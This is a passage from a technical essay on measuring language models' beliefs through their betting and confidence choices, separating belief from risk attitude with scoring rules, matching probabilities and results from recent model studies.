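A researcher can invert the formula to infer a belief of 70% from a $40 stake only if the agent has logarithmic utility. The table uses the CRRA coefficient r from the lottery tests, where r = 0 means risk-neutral and r = 1 means logarithmic utility.

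| r | Stake at 70% belief | Belief implied by a $40 stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 50% |
| 0.5 | $69 | 60% |
| 1 | $40 | 70% |
| 2 | $21 | 84% |

The side an agent bets on is more reliable evidence of its belief than the size of its bet. Risk aversion reduces the stake but never makes the other side attractive, whereas a love of risk can. For example, an agent whose utility is the square of its money might believe Yes has a 20% chance when the price of Yes is 25%. Betting on Yes loses money on average, but it turns $100 into $400 if it wins, and the agent prefers that to a likely gain of $33 on No. At a price of 50%, where both sides pay the same, even this agent would pick the side it thinks is more likely.

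### Stakes follow habits as well as beliefs

Models that manage their own betting money rarely stake the full Kelly fraction. *KellyBench* (2026), a test in which models bet on a long series of matches, reports that GPT-5.4 mostly staked a flat 4% to 8% of its money and that Claude Opus 4.6 staked 0.15 to 0.25 times the Kelly fraction. This caution is well justified, because the Kelly formula treats any disagreement with the market as a real advantage. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), this led to bets so large that many models' simulated returns fell to −100%.

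But this caution misleads anyone who infers a model's belief from its stake. A model with $100 that is 70% sure and stakes a quarter of the Kelly fraction will bet $10 at a price of 50%. Someone who assumes it staked the full Kelly fraction would infer that it is only 55% sure.

Recent wins and losses also change how much a model bets. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) let six models choose bets between $5 and $100. The share of their balance that they bet rose by 58% after one loss and by 28% after a win. When the bet was fixed at $10, the share rose by 10% after a loss, only because the balance had shrunk. If the odds haven't changed, an agent with logarithmic utility bets the same share after a win as after a loss. The size of these bets, like that of Todasco's fictional-currency bets, therefore reflects more than the models' beliefs.

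### Betting against a crowd's forecast

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested whether seven models bet in line with the probabilities they report. The models, none of them recent, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

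The researchers first tested the models on a problem with a known answer. A market put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 25%, and the model had $100 and logarithmic utility. The right bet is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75 of the money, or about $33, on heads. Most of the models could bet correctly in artificial cases like this, even though one of the two worked examples in the prompt appears to be wrong. That example recommends betting $13.30 on No for a belief of 15%, but the formula gives $40.

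In the main experiment, the researchers used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as whether a leading AI company will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Each question had at least 100 forecasters and opened after 1 January 2025, the latest date covered by any of the models' training data. The researchers first got the model's probability, either by asking for a number or by reading the token probabilities of "T" and "F". In a separate request, they showed the model the crowd's probability as a market price and told it to bet to maximise either linear or logarithmic utility.

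They then calculated the best bet given the model's reported probability and measured how far the actual bet was from it. With logarithmic utility, most models ended up further from their own best bet than if they had bet nothing, and also did worse than a bettor who considers every event 50% likely. Poor arithmetic could in principle explain these distances. If the best bet is $40, for example, betting $90 is further from it than not betting.

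Which side a model bets on is a fairer test, because choosing a side requires no formula. No model bet on the side implied by its reported probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. Each model mostly chose the same sides when told to use logarithmic instead of linear utility, with a correlation of about 85% to 90%, so random choices can't explain the result.

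A model should sometimes bet on the outcome it considers less likely. If it believes Yes has a 20% chance and the price is 5%, it should buy Yes because the share is cheap, even though it will probably lose. A model that simply bets on the likelier outcome would buy No and be counted as inconsistent. The coin-toss warm-up can't reveal this mistake because both outcomes are equally likely. A better warm-up would use a draw with a stated 20% chance of winning at a price of 5%. The published prompt for the main experiment may also have pushed models towards Yes, because its only worked example has a belief ten percentage points above the price.

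### The price is evidence

A more serious problem is that the models reported their probabilities before they saw the price. The price reflects the views of at least 100 forecasters, some of whom know about events after the model's training ended. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls such crowd estimates the most powerful single input when they are available. A sensible model should therefore update its probability when it sees the price, and bet according to the new probability.

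Whether this could reverse a bet or only shrink it depends on how the model combines its own belief with the price. If the model starts at 60% and the price is 90%, moving its belief part of the way towards 90% would only shrink the bet.

| Treatment of the price | New belief | Best side |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 60% | No |
| Average the two | 75% | No |
| Adopt it | 90% | Neither |
| Treat it as independent evidence | 93% | Yes |

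In the last row, the model multiplies the odds. A belief of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1 and a price of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so their product is 13.5 to 1, or 93%. This is correct if the event was 50% likely to begin with and the crowd's evidence doesn't overlap with the model's. The overlap is probably large on Metaculus, so adopting the price would usually be wiser. But a model that adopted the price would have no reason to bet on either side, and the prompt required a bet, so its choice of side would be arbitrary.

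Pal and colleagues' paper has no control for this. Its published betting prompt tells the model, which has just read the price, to form its own estimate and compare the two, but the analysis uses the earlier probability, not this new estimate. The prompt's wording may also matter. According to the 2025 version, the prompt stressed that the market was fair, which gives a model a reason to adopt the price, but the prompt printed with the revision describes the market as inefficient.

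An experiment in the 2025 version also suggests that models update their probabilities badly when given new information. The researchers asked for the probability that a patient had diabetes, then revealed more measurements and asked again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. So a model might adjust its belief too far after seeing a price, then bet quite consistently with that mistaken belief.

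A model's decisions can also change without a matching change in its stated probabilities. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), models faced questions whose answers nobody could know. When fabricated evidence was added, the share of cases in which they committed to a decision rose by 48 percentage points, but their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%.

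To settle the matter for the Metaculus bets, a researcher would need to ask for the probability again, showing the price but offering no bet. If the bets fit the second probability and not the first, the models updated on the price. If they fit neither, the models bet against the probabilities they report. The researcher could also offer the same bets at random prices and tell the model that the prices are random. A random price sets the payoffs but is no evidence about the event, so the first probability should determine which side the model takes.

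### Bets at odds that aren't a forecast

Two recent studies include parts of this control, though neither repeats the Metaculus experiment. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a description of a case, such as a student who might drop out, and averaged five estimates of the outcome's probability. In a new conversation, they added payoffs and asked for both a probability and a decision. They presented the payoffs in eight ways, including as a bet.

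The models showed both faults. When they answered directly, the payoffs moved their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between answers. The models had no good reason to change their estimates, because the cost of helping a student is no evidence about whether the student will drop out. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. For three of the larger models, reasoning before answering cut these contradictions to between 5% and 8%. Comparing each decision only with the first estimate, as Pal and colleagues did, would not have distinguished the two faults.

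*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) included much stronger models. Its bets gained 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event occurred and lost 1 point otherwise, so the break-even probabilities were 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The researchers chose these payoffs themselves and used the same four for every case, so the odds gave no information about the outcome. The cases concerned kidney disease, players' hidden roles in the game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments.

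GPT-5.6 Terra switched from declining to betting at beliefs close to the thresholds. Weaker models followed the thresholds less closely and often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision under a stated probability threshold. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this difference. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other responses.

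*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with this. It infers a model's belief from the threshold at which its decisions switch, and finds that the inferred belief matches the reported one more closely for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than for Llama 4 or for Qwen 3.6 without reasoning.

The large gap on Metaculus is therefore a poor guide to current leading models. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from removing the informative price, because the studies differed in both. Smolin and Wilder's bets also all had thresholds below 50%, so they don't show how a model behaves when it should bet only if nearly certain. A later section covers tests, such as those in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), that compare beliefs with actions without assuming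 a utility function.

### Searching and standing firm

The Metaculus bets are about events in the world. Pal and colleagues' other two experiments examine a model's confidence in its own answers, though neither uses a bet.

In one experiment, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could call a search tool instead of answering. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and told them to use it only if unsure. Searching carried no penalty, so always searching was the best strategy for accuracy alone, and the prompt didn't specify how unsure a model had to be before searching. The researchers therefore measured only whether searches became rarer as confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated a rank correlation, where +1 means that searching fell with each step up in confidence and −1 means that it rose with each step.

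In the other experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it kept the answer. They used the same measure, with +1 meaning that the model always stood firm more often when it was more confident. These are averages over four sets of questions, in programming, general facts, science and mathematics:

| Model | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence from repeated answers |
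|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not tested |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

Llama's result depends on how the researchers measured its confidence. On the factual questions, its score was −0.89 with token probabilities, which means it tended to keep the answers it was less confident in. With repeated answers, the same decisions scored +0.64, which means it tended to keep the answers it was more confident in. The score is also imprecise because it is a rank correlation over only ten groups. It ignores the size of the differences, so a model that kept 90% of its least confident answers and 91% of its most confident ones could score +1.

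A user's objection is evidence, like a market price. If the user's verdicts are right 70% of the time, an objection should lower a model's confidence from 80% to 63%, in which case it should keep its answer, or from 60% to 39%, in which case it should reconsider. Pal and colleagues didn't state how reliable the user was, so nobody can calculate how often the models should have given way. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) avoids this problem. The researchers told each model in the prompt how accurate the model advising it was, then compared its change in confidence with the ideal change.

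Pal and colleagues also checked whether better calibrated confidence predicted behaviour better. They compared the average calibration error and consistency of each method of measuring confidence.

| Method | Calibration error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.428 | 0.472 |
| Stated confidence | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Repeated answers | 0.117 | 0.614 |

Stated confidence was almost as well calibrated as confidence from repeated answers, but it predicted behaviour much less well. Even the badly calibrated token probabilities predicted behaviour better. Three averages are too few to establish a general relationship between calibration and consistency, and the researchers didn't apply every method to every model. Still, there is no reason to expect a close link, because calibration compares confidence with the facts and consistency compares it with behaviour. More accurate models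 tended to be more consistent, but the correlation was moderate.

### Fair odds on the model's own answers

A researcher can also ask the model for fair odds on its answer, meaning the odds at which a bet on the answer would break even on average. If the model is 60% sure, fair odds are 6 to 4. Pawitan and Holmes tried this with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025, first released in December 2024). The models answered 187 yes-or-no questions about what caused an event, then gave fair odds that their answers were correct.

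The prompt gave the model good reason to set its odds honestly, because another person could either bet a dollar at those odds or make the model take that side of the bet. If the model is 70% sure of its answer but offers even odds, the other person can back the answer and win an average of $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40 from the model. If the model sets the odds too high, the other person can profit by betting against the answer.

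GPT-4o gave odds of 1 to 1 on 55% of its answers, and on 81% with a shorter prompt that only asked for fair odds. Even odds on a yes-or-no question imply 50% confidence, the same as a guess, but GPT-4o was right 67% of the time, which would justify odds of about 2 to 1. It had also reported at least 95% confidence in 40% of its answers. After giving even odds, it kept 96% of its answers when asked to think again.

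Pawitan and Holmes conclude that GPT-4o misunderstood the request, perhaps because they had told it to be brief. The word "fair" may have contributed, since a fair coin has even odds. The other models seem to have interpreted the question differently. GPT-4 Turbo gave even odds 22% of the time and odds below 1 on all its other answers. It probably wrote those odds the wrong way round, since taken literally they mean that the answers were probably wrong and that it should have given the opposite ones. Mistral gave odds above 1 on nearly all its answers. The researchers inverted all odds below 1 to make the models comparable, but even then the odds were significantly related to accuracy only for GPT-4o.

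These results are dated, and there appears to be no published repeat with newer models. A new version could avoid the ambiguous notation by asking the model whether it would buy a ticket that pays $1 if its answer is right. The price could be drawn at random, which would be natural because no market exists for the model's own answers. The model would have to be told that the price is random, because otherwise it could take a low price as a hint that its answer is wrong.

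## Designs that separate belief from risk attitude

The price a model would pay for a ticket that pays out if its answer is correct depends on both its belief that the answer is correct and its attitude to risk. Economists have long had the same problem with human subjects and have developed several designs to separate the two.

### One cutoff, many explanations

Suppose a model can bet on its own answers, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, and it takes the bet only when it states at least 80% confidence. A risk-neutral agent would take the bet whenever it believed its answer was more than 50% likely to be right.

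The model may be risk-averse. The CRRA formula for lotteries doesn't work with negative payoffs, so we can use constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) instead:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) / a,

where a is positive for a risk-averse agent and approaches zero for a risk-neutral one. An agent with belief p accepts the bet when

p(1 − e^(−a)) > (1 − p)(e^a − 1).

Since e^a − 1 equals e^a × (1 − e^(−a)), this simplifies to p / (1 − p) > e^a. At the cutoff, a = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the model believes the 80% it states, a is ln 4, or about 1.39.

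The model may instead be risk-neutral and act as if its chance of being right were 50% whenever it states 80%. Its choices would be the same. Many combinations of milder risk aversion and a belief between 50% and 80% would also produce those choices.

| Operative belief when the model states 80% | Risk aversion a that fits the cutoff |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 65% | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
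| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

Offering more bets of the same kind doesn't separate belief from risk attitude. If the penalty rises to 3, a model with a = 1.39 that believes its stated confidence should accept only when that confidence is above 98.8%. A risk-neutral model would behave identically if it treated a stated 98.8% as 75%, the break-even threshold for that penalty. Whatever the utility function, the cutoff in stated confidence rises with the penalty, so there is always a possible risk-neutral model that treats each cutoff as the break-even threshold and makes the same choices. To tell these models apart, a researcher needs either a gamble with a known probability or a payment for which the shape of the utility function doesn't matter.

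### How risk aversion pulls a report towards 50%

Scoring a stated probability with the squared-error rule leaves the problem in place. Suppose the model reports a probability r and receives 1 − (1 − r)² points if its answer is right and 1 − r² if it is wrong. With CARA utility, its best report satisfies

ln(r / (1 − r)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) − a(2r − 1).

The term 2r − 1 is the difference between the two payoffs, which a risk-averse agent wants to narrow. If the agent's belief is 80% and a = 1.39, its best report is 70%, which earns 0.91 or 0.51 points. An honest report of 80% would earn 0.96 or 0.36.

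The table shows the best reports for the same agent, first with these payments and then with payments ten times as large.

| Belief | Report, payments up to 1 point | Report, payments up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 51% |
| 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 90% | 80% | 57% |

Larger payments make the distortion worse, even though a researcher might raise them to encourage careful answers. The distortion can also hide overconfidence. An agent that is 80% confident but reports 70% looks calibrated if it is right 70% of the time.

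### Measuring the distortion and undoing it

*A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) proposes measuring how far each person's reports differ from their beliefs and then correcting the reports. The researcher first uses the scoring rule to ask about many events with known probabilities, such as draws from an urn, and plots a curve that links those probabilities to the reports. The researcher then asks about the event of interest under the same rule and uses the curve to convert the report into a belief. In the example with small payments, the agent would report 70% for a draw with a known 80% chance, so a report of 70% about its own answer would indicate a belief of 80%.

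This correction assumes that the agent distorts its beliefs about its own answers in the same way as it distorts the known odds. It also needs precise reports. With the larger payments in the table, beliefs from 60% to 90% produce reports between 51% and 57%, so rounding reports to the nearest 5% would erase most of the information.

In *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2016) show how a correction of this kind changes measured confidence in people. Their subjects judged which of two cities had the larger population. One group stated their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Another group chose between a bet that paid £10 if the answer was right and a series of sure amounts, and the researchers used the amount at which each person switched as a measure of confidence. The researchers had already measured everyone's risk attitudes with a separate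 task.

A person who is 67% sure should value the bet at £6.70 if she is risk-neutral. With square-root utility, she would value it at only £4.49, because 0.67 × √10 is the square root of 4.49. A researcher who ignored her risk aversion would conclude that she was 45% sure.

The group that stated percentages showed the familiar pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. The group that chose between bets and sure amounts was generally underconfident. Correcting for risk attitude raised the estimates of that group's confidence, which significantly reduced the underconfidence but didn't eliminate it. In a risk-averse group that already looked overconfident, the same correction would reveal even more overconfidence.

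Murad and colleagues also found that people who were more willing to take risks stated higher confidence, even though their payment didn't depend on the confidence they stated. Unpaid confidence reports may be related to risk attitude too, perhaps because optimism affects both.

A language model asked about a draw with an 80% chance may just copy the 80% from the prompt, which people are less likely to do. The correction curve would then show no distortion, even if the model distorts its reports when the prompt gives no probability. Correcting the reports with a risk coefficient from lotteries could instead add a distortion, because the models tested by Fang and colleagues didn't seem to adjust their reports to the scoring rule at all. If a model reports its true belief of 70%, for example, the correction might wrongly change it to 80%.

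### Paying in chances of one prize

Another approach makes risk attitude irrelevant by paying participants in chances of winning one fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2009) describe it in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*. The participant reports a probability r that an event will happen. The researcher then calculates the squared error, which is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The participant wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than the random number.

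A participant with belief p who reports r has an overall chance of winning of

p(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²,

which is largest when r = p. With a belief of 80%, an honest report gives an 84% chance of winning, and a report of 70% gives 83%. There are only two possible outcomes, the prize or no prize. Any agent that prefers the prize should want the highest chance of it, whether its utility is curved or straight.

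The proof requires the agent to combine the chances correctly. An agent that is 80% sure of its answer must see that a 96% chance of winning if the answer is right and a 36% chance if it is wrong amount to an 84% chance overall. The proof doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility. Hossain and Okui show that the rule also works for many agents who weight probabilities unevenly, as long as they always prefer a higher overall chance of the prize.

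Hossain and Okui tested the binarized rule on 153 students in Japan, who reported the chance of drawing a ball of a given colour from an urn whose contents they knew. Each student made one paid report under the binarized rule and one under the ordinary squared-error rule. The reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed the result using a separate group of people for each rule. But Hossain and Okui acknowledge that in a 1999 experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, paying in lottery chances didn't make people risk-neutral and worked much worse than paying money.

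### Matching the answer with a known chance

A matching probability also relies on a single prize, but the agent faces a simpler comparison. Suppose a model can choose between 100 points if its answer is right and a draw that gives 100 points with a known chance of x. If it prefers its answer when x is 60% and the draw when x is 70%, its matching probability is between 60% and 70%. The prize is the same in both options, so the curvature of utility cancels out. Uneven weighting of probabilities also cancels out, provided the agent weights both kinds of chance in the same way.

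To get the number from one reply, the researcher asks for the matching probability m and then draws x at random between 0 and 1. If x is at most m, the agent wins the prize if its answer is right. If x is larger than m, it wins the prize with a chance of x. For an agent with belief p, the overall chance of winning is

mp + (1 − m²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (m − p)²/2,

so its best report is m = p. This is the pricing mechanism of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak with chances of a prize in place of sums of money.

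*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) traces the method to a 1961 paper by Smith. Karni's 2009 version has two forms, which Hao and Houser (2011) compared in the laboratory. In the declarative form, people state the probability directly. In the clock form, the known chance rises step by step until they would rather bet on it than on the event they are judging. The clock form measured beliefs more accurately when enough participants didn't understand the incentives.

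Matching probabilities have given encouraging results with people. Murad and colleagues describe an experiment by Urbig and others in which people's average matching probability for a ten-question quiz was extremely close to their actual success rate.

Giving a model a series of separate choices is probably better than asking it for a number, because it then only has to choose between two tickets and doesn't need to interpret a scoring formula. The researcher can vary x and estimate the value at which the model is equally likely to choose either ticket, with the same precautions as in the lottery tests. The Delegate Game that Ackerman adapted for language models is similar, because the model weighs its own answer against a teammate's known accuracy.

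Both methods give only weak incentives for precision. Misreporting by 10 percentage points lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point under the binarized rule and by half a percentage point under the matching method. An agent that wants to avoid the effort of working out the best reply therefore loses little by giving a rough one.

### A worked protocol

The following protocol, whose figures are invented, combines matching probabilities with lotteries. The researcher selects 400 answers to which a model assigned about 80% confidence and collects five measurements.

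| Measurement | Procedure | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask how likely the answer is to be right | 80% |
| Matching probability | Offer 100 points if the answer is right, or 100 points with a chance of x | Indifferent at x = 65% |
| Hit rate | Check the answers | 55% right |
| Lottery cutoff | Offer +1/−1 bets on draws with stated odds | Accepts half the time at 65% |
| Betting cutoff | Offer +1/−1 bets on the model's answers | Accepts half the time when it states 80% |

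The model's stated confidence exceeds its hit rate by 25 points. Taking the matching probability as its operative belief, we can split the gap into two parts:

80 − 55 = (80 − 65) + (65 − 55) = 15 + 10.

The model states a probability 15 points higher than the one it acts on, which we can call misreporting without implying any intention to deceive. The other 10 points are mistaken belief, because the model also acts as if it were right more often than it is. A program that makes decisions for the model could remove the misreporting by using the matching probability instead of the stated confidence. Correcting the mistaken belief would still require information about how often the model is right.

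Checking calibration alone can miss both faults. If the model stated 80% confidence, had a matching probability of 90% and was right 80% of the time, its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it would act on beliefs 10 points too high.

The lotteries then give the risk attitude. The model accepts a +1/−1 bet on a draw half the time when the stated chance of winning is 65%, so its a is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. This also explains why the model in the opening example needs to state 80% before it will bet. It treats its own stated 80% as a 65% chance, the lowest at which it will risk a point. Taking the stated 80% at face value would have put a at 1.39, more than twice as high.

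The lotteries and the bets on answers should have the same payoffs and allow the model the same amount of reasoning. The researcher should also tell the model that the values of x are random.

The five measurements also let the researcher check whether the matching probability and the lottery cutoff together predict when the model will bet on its answers. In the invented case, they do. If the lottery cutoff had been 50%, the model should have accepted nearly all bets on answers with a matching probability of 65%. Accepting only half of them would suggest that it was more cautious about its own answers than about lottery draws, or that it used different beliefs in the two tasks. The protocol can't distinguish between these explanations, but the mismatch would show that one belief and one risk coefficient don't explain the choices.

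The precision of the estimate also depends on sample size. With 400 independent answers, the 95% margin of error for a hit rate of 55% is about 5 percentage points, so the estimate of mistaken belief ranges from about 5 to 15 points, before allowing for error in the matching probability. With 100 answers, the margin would be about 10 points, and the researcher could hardly tell whether there was any mistaken belief.

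The model should give its answers before it is told about any payment for confidence. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, show that such payments can change the answer, much as the logarithmic reward could in Damani and colleagues' training example. If the binarized rule is the only source of payment, a model that is 60% sure of its best answer and says so has a 76% chance of the prize, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% wins it for certain. The matching method avoids this problem because its best overall chance of winning, (1 + p²)/2, rises with the model's confidence in its answer, p. In the same example, the best answer gives a 68% chance of the prize and the deliberately wrong one gives 50%.

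Pęski and Stewart doubt that a researcher can solve this with human participants by concealing the confidence question, since people in a repeated experiment will learn to expect it. A researcher testing a model can collect the answers in one set of conversations and offer the tickets in another. If the model carries no memory between them, the later payment can't influence its answers.

### When the payment rule distorts the report

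A rule that rewards honesty in theory may still produce false reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule with an $8 prize. They told students the chance that a computer had selected a red urn, for example 8 in 10, and then asked for that chance, so the students only had to repeat it. Every student read that honest reports gave the best chance of winning, but only some groups saw the chance of winning for each possible report.

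| Information about the payments | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Chances shown, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Chances not shown | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing students the incentives nearly doubled the share of false reports. Many of these reports moved towards 50%, and students' risk attitudes, measured separately, didn't explain the shift. The payment rule may explain it. When the true chance of red is 80%, lowering the report from 80% to 70% reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Gaining 15 points for a loss of 5 looks attractive if you forget that red is four times as likely as blue. One student noticed that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was, and mostly reported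 50% after that.

The bias was large enough to change the conclusions of another study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, which had found that men were more overconfident than women and that this helped explain why more men entered a tournament. Both findings held up when participants didn't see the details of the payments, but disappeared when they did.

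Researchers could tell people that honest reporting pays and leave out the details. This is reasonable because people know that real money depends on their reports. With a model, little of the incentive would remain, because the prompt would contain only an instruction to be honest, and the researcher would again be measuring stated confidence with a slightly different request. This is another reason to prefer choices between two tickets, where the model can respond to the prize without working through a formula.

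### A preference for betting on oneself

The matching-probability method relies on the agent caring only about its chance of winning the prize, but people often also care how they win. Benoît and colleagues describe experiments by Heath and Tversky in which people stated the probability that their answers were right, then chose between betting on an answer and betting on a random draw with that same probability of winning. On topics they knew well, they preferred to bet on their answers.

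A preference for betting on oneself makes a matching probability too high. To measure the effect, Benoît and colleagues asked students in Amsterdam and Munich to estimate their chance of finishing in the top half on a logic quiz. One group compared a bet on the quiz with a random draw, as in the usual method. For the other group, the alternative was a bet on their own performance in a memory task they had already completed, so both options were bets on themselves. The researchers adjusted the payment for each student's success rate on the memory task, so that the chances of winning were the same as for the first group.

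The average report was 64.2% with the random draw, which is the usual method, and 54.5% with the memory task. A well-calibrated group would average 50%, so the usual method showed 14.2 points of overconfidence. At least 9.7 of those points (68%) came from motives other than money. Benoît and colleagues estimate that people's wish to bet on themselves raised their reports by about 18%.

An effect of that size would change the diagnosis in the worked protocol. If the model inflated its matching probability by 18%, the measured 65% would correspond to a belief of 65/1.18, or about 55%. This matches its hit rate, so the apparent 10 points of mistaken belief would disappear. We have no reason to assume that a model shares these students' preference, but the diagnosis depends on assuming that it has no such preference.

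An agent may also have the opposite preference and avoid betting on its own answer simply because the draw has stated odds and the answer doesn't. Its matching probability would then be too low.

The solution of Benoît and colleagues is easy to adapt by replacing the random draw with a bet on the model's own past answers. For example, the researcher could tell the model that 70% of a set of its past answers were right, then offer 100 points if an answer picked at random from that set is right. If the matching probability changes when this bet replaces a 70% random draw, the model is responding to the source of the uncertainty as well as the odds.

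### When being right changes the value of the prize

A deeper problem arises if the prize is worth more or less to an agent when its answer is right, which economists call state-dependent utility. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) gives the example of a woman who believes her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. If money would be worth twice as much to her then, she would bet as if his chance were 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

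The same thing can happen with an answer. Let the prize be worth k times as much to a model if its answer is right as it is if the answer is wrong. Betting on the answer is then worth pk, and a draw with a chance of x is worth x(pk + 1 − p), so the matching probability is

m = pk / (pk + 1 − p).

A matching probability of 65% could come from a belief of 65% with k = 1, a belief of 55% with k = 1.52, or a belief of 80% with k = 0.46. Paying with a single prize doesn't solve this form of the identification problem. Hossain and Okui accept this as a limitation of their rule. They cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can recover the belief of an agent with a personal stake in the event unless the researcher knows the agent's utility function completely.

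An agent that values being right for its own sake may have such a stake. If being right only adds a fixed amount to its utility, the matching probability doesn't change, because the agent's choice of ticket doesn't affect whether the answer is right. The method fails if being right also changes how much the prize matters to the agent. For example, an agent that is already satisfied with a right answer may care less about another 100 points. A researcher can't discover this by offering more bets on the same answer, because they all involve the same unknown k.

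Tsakas avoids this problem by asking about a related event in which the agent has no stake. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial and has a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. The researcher asks his wife how likely he is to have received the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Once it is settled whether he recovers, she has no reason to care which treatment he had, so ordinary bets can reveal these two beliefs.

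Say her answers are 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. If R is his overall chance of recovery in the trial, the two cases must average to the known 50%:

0.25R + 0.5625(1 − R) = 0.5, which gives R = 0.2.

So there is a 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% chance that he receives the placebo and recovers. Dividing this by the 50% chance that he receives the placebo gives 10%, the probability she assigns to his recovering without the drug.

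Tsakas also suggests using evidence of uncertain reliability, which would suit a model better. The researcher could tell the model that a reviewer had judged its answer right, but that there was a 50% chance the reviewer was guessing at random. The model would then bet on whether the reviewer was guessing, once assuming its answer was right and once assuming it was wrong.

This design requires beliefs that are closely consistent with one another. If the wife had said 60% instead of 56.25%, the calculation would have put her belief at 14% instead of 10%. Matta and colleagues, and Andrews and Sarkar, found that language models often give probabilities that contradict one another, so errors in the calculation could easily be larger than the effect of k that it is meant to remove.

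## Studies that record confidence and choice together

Three recent studies of belief and choice do not use matching probabilities, which would show what a model believes about its answer whatever its attitude to risk. Instead, the researchers asked models for a probability or a danger rating, recorded what the models then did, and compared the two. This method needs only ordinary questions, and one set of data can provide evidence about both belief and risk attitude. But the conclusions depend on what the researchers assume the stated number means.

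### Nine contracts in a row

The coding contracts of Barkan and colleagues come closest to a bet on the model's own work. The researchers told the model it was a software contractor. For each contract, the model read a programming task, then stated its chance of solving it in one attempt and accepted or declined, all in one line. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had passed the tests, gaining $1 for a pass and losing $1 for a failure. If it declined, it did not learn whether it would have succeeded. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, so by the ninth a model could have eight results to learn from. As in their other test on short problems, the researchers switched reasoning off.

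The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. (GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and worked through a slightly altered set.) Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns. The researchers used each pattern once, so the next contract is solvable in exactly half the sequences, whatever came before it. A model that has failed five times in a row has good reason to think it is overconfident, but no reason to expect the sixth task to be harder than usual. The set leaves out tasks that some models solve and others don't, which are probably the hardest to judge, so choosing well among real contracts would be more difficult.

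If a model accepts a share A of the solvable contracts and a share B of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is (A − B)/2 dollars. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents. A model that accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 93% of the unsolvable ones earns 2.5 cents. If it instead accepts 61% and 39%, it earns 11 cents. Its AUROC could be about 0.65 in both cases, so it may earn more only because it requires more confidence before accepting, without being any better at telling the tasks apart.

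Barkan and colleagues found that profits rose mainly in this way. They publish the results only as curves, but the models clearly differ in how they changed between the first contract and the ninth.

| Model | Contracts accepted | Mean stated confidence | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | Almost no change | Almost no change | Stayed near zero |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Fell to about half by the fifth contract | Fell somewhat | Rose |
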